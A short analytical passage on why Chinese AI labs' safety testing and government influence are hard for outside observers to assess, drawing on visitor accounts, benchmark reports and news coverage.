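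Safety testing by Chinese labs and the state can be hard for outsiders to follow. DeepSeek reportedly completed a risk evaluation in 2025 but never published it. ChinAI noted that CAICT's safety benchmark included topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", but that the benchmark's May 2025 update reported only how often models made things up. If labs are running unpublished tests for officials, regulation affects their safety conduct more than outsiders can tell.

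Official pressure can be hidden too. Lab leaders told Graylin in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models, while news reports described talks about closing them. The Asia Society suggested three explanations: the leaders didn't yet know, officials disagreed among themselves, or officials were considering something narrower than a general ban. The leaders might also have preferred not to discuss the talks with an American visitor. If so, interviews will tend to understate the state's influence.

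The interviews also overlap. Lingua Sinica's writer travelled with Nathan Lambert, who wrote Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, so their accounts are not independent. The hosts wanted to impress influential foreigners. Lambert saw no sign of senior officials steering technical decisions, but the companies were unlikely to show him one.

These visitors mostly quote researchers and other staff, not the labs' leaders. Lambert found that few researchers had developed opinions about AI's long-term social risks, and that they saw their job as building the best model. He first attributed this to humility, then revised the passage to add that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. A researcher who shows little interest in a visitor's question about catastrophe may therefore have no opinion or may have learned not to share it.
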